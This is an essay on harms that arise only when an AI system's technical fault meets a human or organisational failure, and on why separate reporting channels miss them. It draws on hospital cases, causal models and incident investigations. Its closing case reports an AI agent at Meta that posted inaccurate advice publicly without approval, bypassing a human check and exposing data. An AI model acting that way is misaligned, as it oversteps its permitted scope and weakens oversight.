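# Failures that no single reporting channel can see

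## Reporting channels and the harms that fall between them

Organisations learn about failures in their technology through reporting channels, the routes by which people or machines detect and record events. Examples include incident forms filled in by hospital staff, patient complaints, automatic logs, insurance claims and reports to regulators. Different people built these channels for different purposes, and the records are mostly kept separate. This works well enough for events with one cause, but badly for harms that occur only when both the technology and the work around it go wrong, because the two failures tend to leave traces in different places.

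In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI model to read chest scans. The model marks each scan as clear or suspicious and raises an alarm for the suspicious ones. A radiologist must approve every result before it goes to the patient's doctor. One evening, the only radiologist on shift has already dismissed dozens of false alarms. Then the model misses a small tumour and marks the scan clear. She glances at the scan and approves the result. When the patient comes back five months later, the tumour has spread.

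The model's misreading of the scan is a technical fault, meaning a defect or wrong output in the technology itself. The radiologist's hasty approval is a human failure. It resulted partly from a domain failure, meaning a failure in the work that the technology serves, because the rota left one person to check everything. In a software company, a domain failure might be an access rule that gives a program more permissions than its job needs. The patient's injury is a joint failure, meaning a harm that needs both a technical fault and a human or domain failure. The radiologist's haste would have done no harm if the model had read the scan correctly, and she would probably have caught the misreading if she had been less tired.

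In a 2006 report on medical devices for children, the US National Academies described a series of adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Most arose from a weakness in a device combined with the circumstances of its use. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) trace a similar path for AI in five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a bad output, a human response to it, a changed decision, and an injury. People can interrupt this sequence before it leads to injury, and often do. They cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of those recommendations, 67 reached the final notes. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the system, so even advice that reaches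 the notes need not injure anyone. A correct output can also do harm, for example by triggering more referrals than a clinic can absorb, but that is a domain failure without a technical fault and so not a joint failure.

If the radiologist had caught the tumour, the misreading would have been a near miss, which is an error that could have caused harm but was caught or had no effect. Near misses matter because half of a joint failure, seen by itself, usually looks like one. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. Definitions of an incident also differ on whether to include them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts near harm as an incident, while the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported only when harm has happened.

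Two well-known tendencies make the radiologist's lapse easy to believe. Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alarms when many are false or unimportant. Intensive care staff may face more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, according to *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that researchers first described this bias in aviation. It also covers an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

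One hospital can easily have both habits, trusting the software too little and trusting it too much. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a nurse who dismisses the night's third sepsis alert by reflex, and a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system had flagged nothing. The radiologist in the example has both habits. She hurries because she has seen so many false alarms, and a scan without an alarm looks safe to her. The same software produced the false alarms and missed the tumour, so its errors and hers aren't independent. This is one reason why the number of injured patients can't be worked out from the model's error rate and the reviewer's error rate alone.

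### What each channel holds

The vendor's log has an entry for the scan, with a time, a software version and the result "clear". It shows no error, because the program ran normally and a human approved the result. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that such logs document each step of the software's work but may lack the clinical setting in which a mistake occurred. The vendor cannot always investigate further. Two of the 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States interviewed by Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* described hospital data rules as an obstacle to giving vendors the patient data that monitoring may require. Several also said that colleagues log AI errors unevenly. Some departments have a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the model, but it would not have helped in the example because the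 radiologist would have pressed "agree".

Staff fill in an incident form only once somebody discovers the tumour. England's national form, set out in NHS England's *LFPSE event question flow v12.4* (2026), has questions about the kind of software, its maker, its version and any reference number from the supplier. It also has questions about whether staff availability played a part and whether people's actions differed from what was intended, but none about how many alarms the reviewer had handled or how long she spent on the approval. According to a note on the flowchart, the questions on people's actions are added when the recorder has answered that none of the listed things, such as devices or software, was involved. Any other answer brings up questions on the thing named. A careful recorder can still put the whole story in the free-text box if she knows it.

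Unlike the log and the form, the patient's complaint covers the months in between. It is unlikely to mention a model, since the patient may never have heard of one. Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Getting the whole story*, matched complaints with staff reports at a large London hospital and found a pair that resembles the example. The patient wrote of having a scan two months earlier but being diagnosed only the day before. The explanation for the delay was in the staff report. The scan had apparently shown a mass, and nobody had alerted the urologist.

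An insurer opens a file only if the patient claims compensation. It then examines who owed the patient care, whether that care fell short and what the injury cost. Because the radiologist signed the result, the insurer will most likely focus on her and the hospital, and will consider the alarms she faced that evening only if a lawyer thinks to raise them.

If the hospital were American, a report might also reach MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) medical device database. According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, an entry can include the brand and model, codes for the device problem and the patient's injury, the operator of the device, a narrative, and whether the manufacturer evaluated the device. No field covers the operator's workload. The FDA warns that nobody can determine the cause or frequency of an event from these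 reports alone. In 2026 the agency began replacing seven databases with a single system, which was due to include MAUDE by the end of May.

### Three ways to miss a joint failure

Sometimes nobody records a failure. The log shows a normal run, the radiologist doesn't know that she overlooked anything, and the patient's decline looks like the ordinary course of cancer. A doctor who does suspect the software may have nowhere to report it; the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed had no clear definition of an "AI adverse event". Active checks could catch such failures, but many organisations don't run them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024. *Navigating uncharted waters* reports that Dutch inspectors visited 13 medical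 device companies in 2023 and 2024 and found insufficient monitoring after sale at every one. Nearly half had no monitoring plan.

In other cases, both halves of the failure are recorded, but each looks minor because each side relies on the other as a safeguard. Suppose the vendor notices that its model misses some small tumours. It opens a low-priority ticket, assuming that a radiologist checks every scan. Meanwhile, the hospital receives a complaint about false alarms on the evening shift and files it as a nuisance because it trusts the software to be accurate.

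Grading rules also make these failures harder to see. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* tells staff to grade an incident by its actual impact on the patient and not to speculate about harm that might have followed. This is reasonable because guesses would make the statistics hard to compare, and staff can raise the grade when they learn more. But when two failures cause harm only in combination, neither has an impact to grade until they combine. Even after harm occurs, the grade depends on who assigns it. Among the events that appeared in both archives at the London hospital, patients described 78 as causing major harm or death, and staff had entered 69.2% of those as no harm, low harm or a near miss. Van Dael and colleagues could not tell which account was more accurate. Some patients may well have blamed the hospital for the course of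 a disease.

Software records are similarly split. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes separate traces from the machine-learning framework, the engine that applies an organisation's rules, infrastructure monitoring, and the governance layer. No single format captures how the system reached a decision. The paper argues that when people log the technical and social parts separately, they lose the interaction between them.

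Third, somebody may record the whole event but under only one cause. An investigator who finds the tumour on the old scan might enter "missed diagnosis", and the radiologist goes on a refresher course. Or the investigator might enter "software fault", and the vendor ships an update. Either entry would be true, but it would close the case with half of the problem unfixed. This is arguably the most misleading of the three outcomes, because the record looks complete. The design of many systems encourages it. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* explains that England's database of serious incidents sorts most of them into single specific types. But *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes an electronic system that could place one event in several error categories.

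Ordinary under-reporting is a different problem, in which people recognise an event but don't report it, perhaps because they are busy or afraid of blame. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. But *The AI incident disclosure shadow* summarises research from other safety-critical industries which suggests that incentives and confidential channels can change recorded incident rates significantly.

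Joint failures differ from under-reporting because they would persist even if everyone reported everything they noticed. The vendor would report another misreading, the radiologist would complain about alarms, and the patient would report a late diagnosis, but no one would put the three together. If an investigator has already recorded the event under one cause, a second report of the same kind adds nothing. The two problems overlap only when nobody has recorded the joint failure, and even then only in part, because the radiologist can't report a tumour she doesn't know she missed.

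### Who can see what when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Suppose the hospital adds one to its booking office. It runs on a language model that another company hosts. The agent reads the approved scan result, concludes that the patient needs no follow-up and proposes cancelling her next appointment. A clerk clicks to confirm. Five parties can now see the event.

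| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The text that reaches its model, the model's reply, the customer's account | Whether the cancellation went through, how the clerk checked it, what became of the patient |
| Deploying organisation (the hospital) | The agent's instructions, tools and permissions; staffing; the patient's file | How the model arrived at its reply; the same fault at other customers |
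| User (the clerk) | The proposal on the screen | The misread scan behind it |
| Affected person (the patient) | The lost appointment and, later, the illness | That a model or an agent took part |
| Regulator | The reports that others send, and what it obtains in an investigation | Events that nobody reports |

The developer sees less than outsiders might expect. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the company cannot reliably join a customer's separate requests into one agent's session. It also cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place, or whether a human later reviews the work of an agent that appears to act alone. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own coding product, so the limit comes largely from who operates the surrounding software. Some human appeared to be involved in 73%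 of the sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent). The company treats this figure as an upper bound, and the figure does not measure how closely the human looked.

An AI agent's developer can see the model calls and the account behind them, and an outside authority can see what the agent does in the world, but neither can connect the two alone. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this the observability gap in *Who Owns This Agent?*. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

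In principle, the deploying organisation has the fullest view. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out the relevant duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act: the system must be able to record events automatically, the deployer must keep the logs it controls, and people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. The paper stresses that keeping a log does not fulfil the duty of oversight. It also quotes a security standard under which logs should record who approved an important action and when. Such entries would at least let someone count how many proposals the clerk had confirmed in the hour before.

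Responsibility for keeping records becomes more diffuse as more organisations are involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to build the logging and deployers to configure and protect it. When several agents work together across organisations, it makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records coherent. After a serious incident with a medical AI product in Europe, the manufacturer has to investigate and issue the final report, but the hospital holds much of the evidence, such as the scans, the model's outputs and information about the effect on the patient. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study in radiology, therefore advises hospital teams to preserve that material and avoid local fixes during the investigation.

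Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that automated monitoring doesn't catch everything the actors miss. They cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some harms come to light only if the person who suffered them reports them. The patient in the example could report a cancelled appointment and a late diagnosis, but she would have no reason to mention an agent, because nobody had told her there was one.

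## Why separate records cannot add up to the whole

Suppose the hospital's records had no gaps, so that the vendor knew exactly how often its model was wrong and the radiology department knew exactly how often its reviewers were careless. They still couldn't work out how many patients were harmed, because neither figure shows how often both failures happen on the same scan.

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong and q the share of reviews that are careless. Every scan with both failures is also a scan with each of them, so the rate of both together can't exceed the smaller of p and q. There is also a minimum. If p and q add up to more than 100%, some scans must have both failures, because there aren't enough scans to keep them apart. This gives:

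max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ rate of both together ≤ min(p, q)

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, and two totals alone cannot give tighter ones. The minimum rarely helps, because it is zero at the low failure rates one would hope for in a hospital. If 70% of outputs were wrong and 80% of reviews were careless, however, at least 50% of scans would have both failures.

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 10,000 are wrong (p = 1%), and reviewers are careless with 50,000 (q = 5%). Suppose also that careful reviews catch every wrong output, careless reviews catch none, and each wrong output that gets through harms one patient. If the two failures are independent, so that reviewers are as likely to be careless with wrong outputs as with correct ones, 5% of the wrong outputs get through and 500 patients are harmed. If reviewers are instead careless with 20% of the wrong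 outputs, 2,000 patients are harmed. The totals are still 10,000 wrong outputs and 50,000 careless reviews, because slightly fewer of the careless reviews are of correct outputs.

| Share of wrong outputs that get a careless review | Wrong outputs | Careless reviews | Careless reviews of correct outputs | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the minimum) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 5% (independence) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 49,500 | 500 |
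| 20% | 10,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% (the maximum) | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The vendor and the department would file identical annual reports in all four cases. Checking more reviews at random wouldn't help much. A supervisor who re-read 1,000 random scans would expect to find about two careless reviews of wrong outputs if the true number of harms was 2,000, and one or none if it was 500. With so few examples, she could hardly tell which number was right. If she could pick out 100 wrong outputs and check how reviewers had handled them, she would expect to find about 20 careless reviews if the number of harms was 2,000, and about 5 if it was 500.

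The missing figure is the pass-through rate, the share of wrong machine outputs that the human reviewer lets through. The vendor doesn't know which reviews were careless and the department doesn't know which outputs were wrong, so neither can calculate it alone. Calculating it would require monitoring outputs and reviews together.

People often fill the gap by multiplying the two rates, which assumes the two failures are independent. In the example, this could understate the harm by a factor of 20. It could also overstate the harm if the model's mistakes were odd enough to make reviewers check more carefully. An underestimate seems more likely for scans, since a faint tumour is hard for both the model and the radiologist to detect, and workload affects how carefully people check.

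Triage, the sorting of records by urgency, makes the problem worse when it is based on the damage done so far, as NHS England's grading is. If 500 of the 10,000 wrong outputs lead to harm, 95% are harmless, and if 2,000 do, 80% are. Of the careless reviews, 96 to 99% have no consequences, so both sides will probably give these records a low priority. When harm takes five months to come to light, as with the patient's tumour, nearly every record looks harmless on the day somebody sorts it.

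If each side then independently keeps one in ten of its low-priority records for follow-up, both records of a joint failure will survive only 1% of the time. Of 2,000 joint failures, about 20 would be left to match later.

### Causes that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have a similar difficulty with diseases that need several causes. *Educational note* explains that the model of causation Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 allows for causes that produce an effect only in combination. In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. A disease can have several sufficient causes, which textbooks often draw as pies with the components as slices. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

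One causal pie for the patient's injury contains the misreading, the hasty approval, and a tumour that grows fast enough for five months to matter. Without any one of them, she would have avoided the injury or suffered it later. Another pie for the same kind of injury might contain no software, for instance when a referral letter is lost.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses made-up rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. The rate is 1 case per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year) among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%.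 If they had never drunk, it would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both causes and count twice. The sum has no upper limit. *The causal pie model* borrows Rothman's example of a household light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source, and puts the total at 500%.

The same thing happens with joint failures. In the case with 2,000 harms, a perfect model would prevent all 2,000, and so would perfect reviewing. If the vendor and the hospital each published the number of harms they could have prevented, the two figures would add up to 4,000. Allowing only one cause per case would avoid the double count, but the split would be arbitrary. If 300 harms were recorded under "software" and the rest under "human error", the model would look like a minor problem, even though correcting it would prevent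 all 2,000 harms.

Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute that went wrong in this way. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that far less than 40% was left over. The estimate may well have been too high, but the subtraction couldn't show that, because a single case of cancer can have several causes and count toward each one's share.

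Their example of two farmers is even closer to the situation of a vendor and a hospital. Chickens get yellow shanks only if they belong to a certain strain and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in one strain and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the cause is diet. Neither has misread the evidence. In the same way, a vendor whose model runs in 50 hospitals might see harm only in the understaffed ones and blame staffing. An understaffed hospital with several AI products might see harm with only one of them and blame the software.

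Solving this problem requires knowing what happens under each combination of causes. *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* proposes an index of how much extra risk a full set of causes produces compared with partial sets, and calculating it requires a separate risk estimate for every combination. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* presents a method that can work from summary statistics instead of individual records, and it assigns shares to whole classes of pies so that the total is exactly 100%. But no method could recover the number of joint failures from the two totals alone, because those totals are the same in every row of the table.

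### Harm without a fault on either side

A joint failure involves something wrong on each side, but harm can also occur when both sides work correctly. Imagine a ward where electronic scales send each child's weight to a program that calculates drug doses. The scales send the weight in pounds, but the program reads the number as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, gets the dose for a child of 44 kilograms, more than twice what she should have. The scales are accurate and the program's arithmetic is correct, so each would pass its own tests, and neither log contains an error to report. This isn't strictly a joint failure, though one could reasonably call the decision to connect the two a domain failure.

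Information theory can describe this problem. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) distinguish information that only one of two sources provides, information that both provide, and information available only by combining them, which they call synergy. Their example of synergy is the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

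Suppose the scales and the program are each equally likely to use pounds or kilograms, and harm follows when their units differ. Before anyone checks either record, the chance of harm is 50%. Learning that the scales use pounds leaves it at 50%, because the program is still equally likely to use either unit. The scales' record alone therefore provides zero bits of information about the harm, as does the program's record alone. Together, the two records show whether harm will follow, so they provide one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

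The exact zero depends on the even odds. If 99% of dosing programs expected kilograms, a scale that sent pounds would be alarming on its own. This is a good argument for common standards, which turn a mismatch into an ordinary fault that people can find by checking only one side.

A joint failure is a milder case. Suppose, again for simplicity, that outputs are wrong half the time and reviews are careless half the time, independently. Harm needs both, so its chance is 25%. Learning that the output was wrong raises the chance to 50%, and learning that it was right rules harm out. On average, each record provides about 0.31 bits of information about whether harm occurred, and the pair provides 0.81, more than the two separate amounts added together. So a vendor or a hospital can use its own records to narrow down which cases might be joint failures, but can't tell which ones are. Researchers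 disagree about how to measure the information that two sources share, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticises Williams and Beer's measure, but the figures here don't depend on which measure is used.

Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes an accident at a chemical plant in England that more reliable parts wouldn't have prevented, because every component worked as specified. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. By coincidence, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

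People can also disagree about which side was at fault even when they agree on the facts. In 1995 an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart labelled "R". In the flight computer, "R" stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and Rozo required the full name. A pilot typed "R" and the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the request to fly towards Rozo led to the wrong entry, from the pilot's failure to check the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. She argues that each is plausible and fully explains the sequence, but that preventing another such accident requires all seven.

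### Reporting under three models of accidents

What an organisation asks its staff to report depends on what it thinks an accident is. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that these assumptions directly shape an investigation and its results, and are easy to overlook.

In the best-known model, the psychologist James Reason compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, 2000). The holes open, close and move about, and harm usually follows only when holes in many slices line up. Some holes are active failures, unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system, like the radiologist's hasty approval. Others result from latent conditions that arise from decisions by designers and managers, like the rota. Reason thinks that nearly all adverse events involve both. He therefore wants organisations to collect near misses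 and minor incidents as well as injuries, and to make clear which mistakes deserve blame, so that staff trust the system enough to report. An organisation can then correct latent conditions before anyone gets hurt.

On this view, a report about one slice is useful even if the person who files it knows nothing about the others. That seems right for repairs, but such a report is less helpful for estimating how often the holes line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing at random. If that means independently, multiplying the two rates gives 500 harms. But Reason's account of latent conditions gives grounds to expect more. He says that they can provoke errors, through understaffing or fatigue, and can also leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as untrustworthy alarms. In the radiologist's case, the false alarms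 both provoked error and weakened the defences.

The Swiss cheese model is also vaguer than its popularity suggests. Perneger surveyed 85 people, mostly from healthcare policy and quality management, who said they knew it well. Only 31% identified an active error as one of the holes, while 33% thought an active error was the alignment of the holes. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession. If the people who design incident forms disagree about what a hole is, their records will be harder to match.

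The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, concerns systems that are both complex, so that failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads quickly. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, says in a summary of Perrow's book that hospitals are both. Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which resulted from four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. A complete archive of earlier failures would therefore have included three of the four, but probably given little warning. Perrow's remedy was to redesign, scale back or abandon the systems that could cause the worst catastrophes.

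The article also points out that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident at a nuclear plant, they blame those conditions. Nobody studies the plants that had A and B but no accident, so investigators may miss a third condition that made the difference. The same problem arises well beyond nuclear plants. For AI, it means that someone has to study the wrong outputs that reviewers caught and the careless reviews that did no harm, as well as an archive of injuries.

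Leveson treats safety as a matter of control. In her model, a system is safe as long as people and machines enforce limits on how its parts interact. At the chemical plant, one such limit would have been that the computer must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Incident reports and audits are feedback about whether the limits hold, and she cites a principle of systems theory that no control system can perform better than its measuring channel. If a form had required staff at the plant to name the component that failed, they would have had no good answer. It would have been more useful to ask them which limit was broken and what the parts on each side were doing.

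She also expects trouble where responsibilities meet. In a steel industry study she cites, 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where different groups worked together, although such areas were a small share of all work areas. At one plant, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport workers stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it.

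Leveson's school disagrees with the other two. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept Perrow's account of complexity and coupling but reject his conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, when engineers can also simplify a design or remove a hazard. They also point out that he looked at accidents that begin with failures, and so left out cases like the chemical plant. Reason recommends learning from organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues reply that those systems are loosely coupled and well understood, so their methods may not work elsewhere.

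In Reason's model, the missing rule about cooling water could fairly be called a latent condition, and therefore a hole, but only someone who looked at the catalyst and the water together would have noticed it. The model is probably good enough for the missed tumour, provided that reports about different slices include something that links them to the same scan. The mismatched units need Leveson's approach. Perrow's warning about surprises applies least to the radiologist, because it is easy to foresee that a tired person will sometimes approve a wrong result.

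### Counting injuries instead

Counting the patients who come to harm seems an easy way around this problem. A cancer registry records late diagnoses whatever their cause. If it showed that the model and its reviewers had together harmed 2,000 patients, dividing that number by the 10,000 wrong outputs would give a pass-through rate of 20%.

It is hard to know which injuries to count, because the registry shows late diagnoses and patients get those for many reasons. Suppose that 20,000 in every million would have had one anyway. With 500 joint failures the total is 20,500, and with 2,000 it is 22,000. A hospital that handles 20,000 scans a year would see about 410 late diagnoses in the first case and 440 in the second. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 20 in either direction, and a change in the mix of patients could easily account for the rest of the difference.

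Even a clear rise in injuries can have rival explanations. Rothman and Greenland describe how women who took oestrogen after menopause were diagnosed considerably more often with cancer of the womb lining. Two researchers suggested that the drug caused bleeding, which sent women to doctors, who found cancers that would otherwise have been found later. If so, the excess should have been greatest among women who had only recently started the drug. It was just as large among long-term users, which ruled out this explanation for all but a small fraction of the cases. To settle the question, researchers needed to know how long the women with cancer had been taking the drug, as well as how many cancers there were.

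A count of injuries also leaves out dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed at least 4,000 people. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the US government later calculated that 17 releases in the United States over 20 years had the same potential for catastrophe. Those releases lacked the other conditions needed for a disaster, such as a particular wind direction or an unwarned population nearby.

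Outcomes are enough for some decisions, though. *Unraveling Causality* distinguishes the questions "what if?" and "why does it happen?". A hospital asks the first when it only wants to know whether patients do better with the software than without it, and a large enough randomised trial can answer that without tracing the cause of any injury. Outcome records may also be enough when an injury indicates its cause, as when a child shows signs of an overdose minutes after an infusion starts.

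People can prevent some of the harm without knowing every cause, as Rothman and Greenland stress. If late diagnoses went up after a hospital installed the model, the hospital could add a second radiologist to the evening shift and might well protect its patients without learning that the model misses small tumours. But it couldn't tell whether the vendor's next update had made the extra radiologist unnecessary, and the vendor's other customers would go on using the same model without a warning.

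## Case investigations: who saw which part

The misread chest scan is an invented example, and such examples tend to fit the argument they illustrate. Investigators have reconstructed some real failures, which are less tidy, in enough detail to show who saw what. The five below come from a hospital, an email service, a social media company, a cloud provider and an AI developer. Each account covers the technical fault, the human or domain failure, the records in each channel, and the people who connected those records.

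### An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco, 2013

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. According to MDedge, a medical news site, he was supposed to take a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. A nurse gave him 38½ tablets. *The Overdose* (2015) is a five-part excerpt from a book in which Robert Wachter, who headed the division of hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case.

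The technical fault was in the ordering screen, which accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a child this light, it defaulted to milligrams per kilogram. A pharmacist had sent back the doctor's first order because it didn't correspond to a whole tablet, and had asked for one 160-milligram tablet instead. The doctor typed 160, and the software multiplied that by the boy's weight of 38.6 kilograms to get 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes the cause as one wrong number in a single field. In Wachter's account, the doctor entered the right number with the wrong unit, so having doctors double-check the number would not have caught the error.

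The word "fault" seems fair for a screen on which such a small slip multiplies a child's dose by 39, though one could dispute it because nothing in the software broke.

The doctor and the pharmacist then each saw a warning about the dose and dismissed it. According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), the hospital's own analysis found an overly complex ordering program, a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, a busy pharmacy where staff were easily distracted, alarm fatigue, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning their seniors or the computer.

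Almost every record from that evening looked normal. The ordering system and the pharmacy's system each held a signed order and a dismissed warning. A robot then picked the 38½ tablets. According to the technology blog Rough Type, the hospital's chief executive had welcomed the robot as a first step towards "eliminating the potential for human error". The robot put the tablets on half a dozen plastic rings, and they went up to the ward.

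The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for 10 months. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scanner showed that the order was for 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was part of a research programme. Then she unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and gave them to him. Hours later he had a seizure, but he recovered.

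The scanner worked as intended. It compares the tablet in a nurse's hand with the order, so it can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a wrong order. The pharmacist's approval, the robot's count and the scan all relied on the same entry on the same screen, so their agreement was very little evidence that the dose was right. Levitt's doubt was the only new information anyone had at that point, and no channel recorded it. She had no obvious reason to report a dose that the scanner had just confirmed.

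The hospital put the parts together in its analysis after the boy recovered, and Wachter then told the story in public. This was easier than in most of the later cases because the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse and all of the software belonged to one organisation. In an interview with UCSF (2015), Wachter stressed that the error happened in a "completely wired environment". Somebody could have followed the order from screen to bedside that evening, but nobody had a reason to until the patient became ill.

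### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service, 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce. They got in by forging tokens, the digital passes a service uses to confirm that a user has signed in. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated for the government and linked the hackers to China in findings published in 2024.

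The attackers forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked on government mailboxes, but Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments failed to check which kind of key had signed a token. Its developers had assumed that a shared software library did the checking.

The organisational failure was that the key still worked after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand after the process contributed to a major outage, and it hadn't yet automated the process. The hackers needed both failures to read government mail, because proper checks would have limited the key to consumer accounts, and retiring it on time should have made it useless.

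Microsoft's email service logged the hackers as ordinary users with valid tokens. Its identity system, which issues tokens, had no record of issuing these. Neither record showed anything wrong on its own, but comparing the tokens issued with the tokens used would, in principle, have exposed the forgeries.

A Microsoft customer, the US State Department, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to search a log of access to individual emails for unusual patterns. The rule raised alerts in mid-June. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. They could run the rule only because the department paid for a more expensive licence that included the log. Many other customers did not have the log, and after the intrusion Microsoft agreed to give more of them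 access.

The State Department knew that somebody was reading its mail in an unusual way, but it couldn't see the key used to forge the tokens. Microsoft could, but it first suspected a more ordinary cause, such as stolen passwords or an infected computer, and took about ten days to work out that the tokens were forged. Discovering the forgery required the department's rule to flag the activity first, and then Microsoft's investigation to identify the cause.

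How the hackers obtained the key is still unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation, involving a file saved when a program crashed. In March 2024 it added that it had found no such file containing the key. The Board criticised the company for taking so long to correct the account, and could not establish how the theft happened either.

### An AI agent's advice at Meta, March 2026

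An employee at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the agent's answer was inaccurate and that the agent posted it on the forum without approval, although only the engineer was supposed to see it.

An employee followed the advice without checking it enough. For almost two hours, other employees could see company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the event its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data.

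The agent also removed a possible check by posting its answer directly. If the answer had gone only to the engineer, the engineer might have noticed the mistake, though this is far from certain. There was probably a domain failure as well, since a company would not normally want one employee's change to open sensitive data to others. The Verge doesn't explain how the change could do this.

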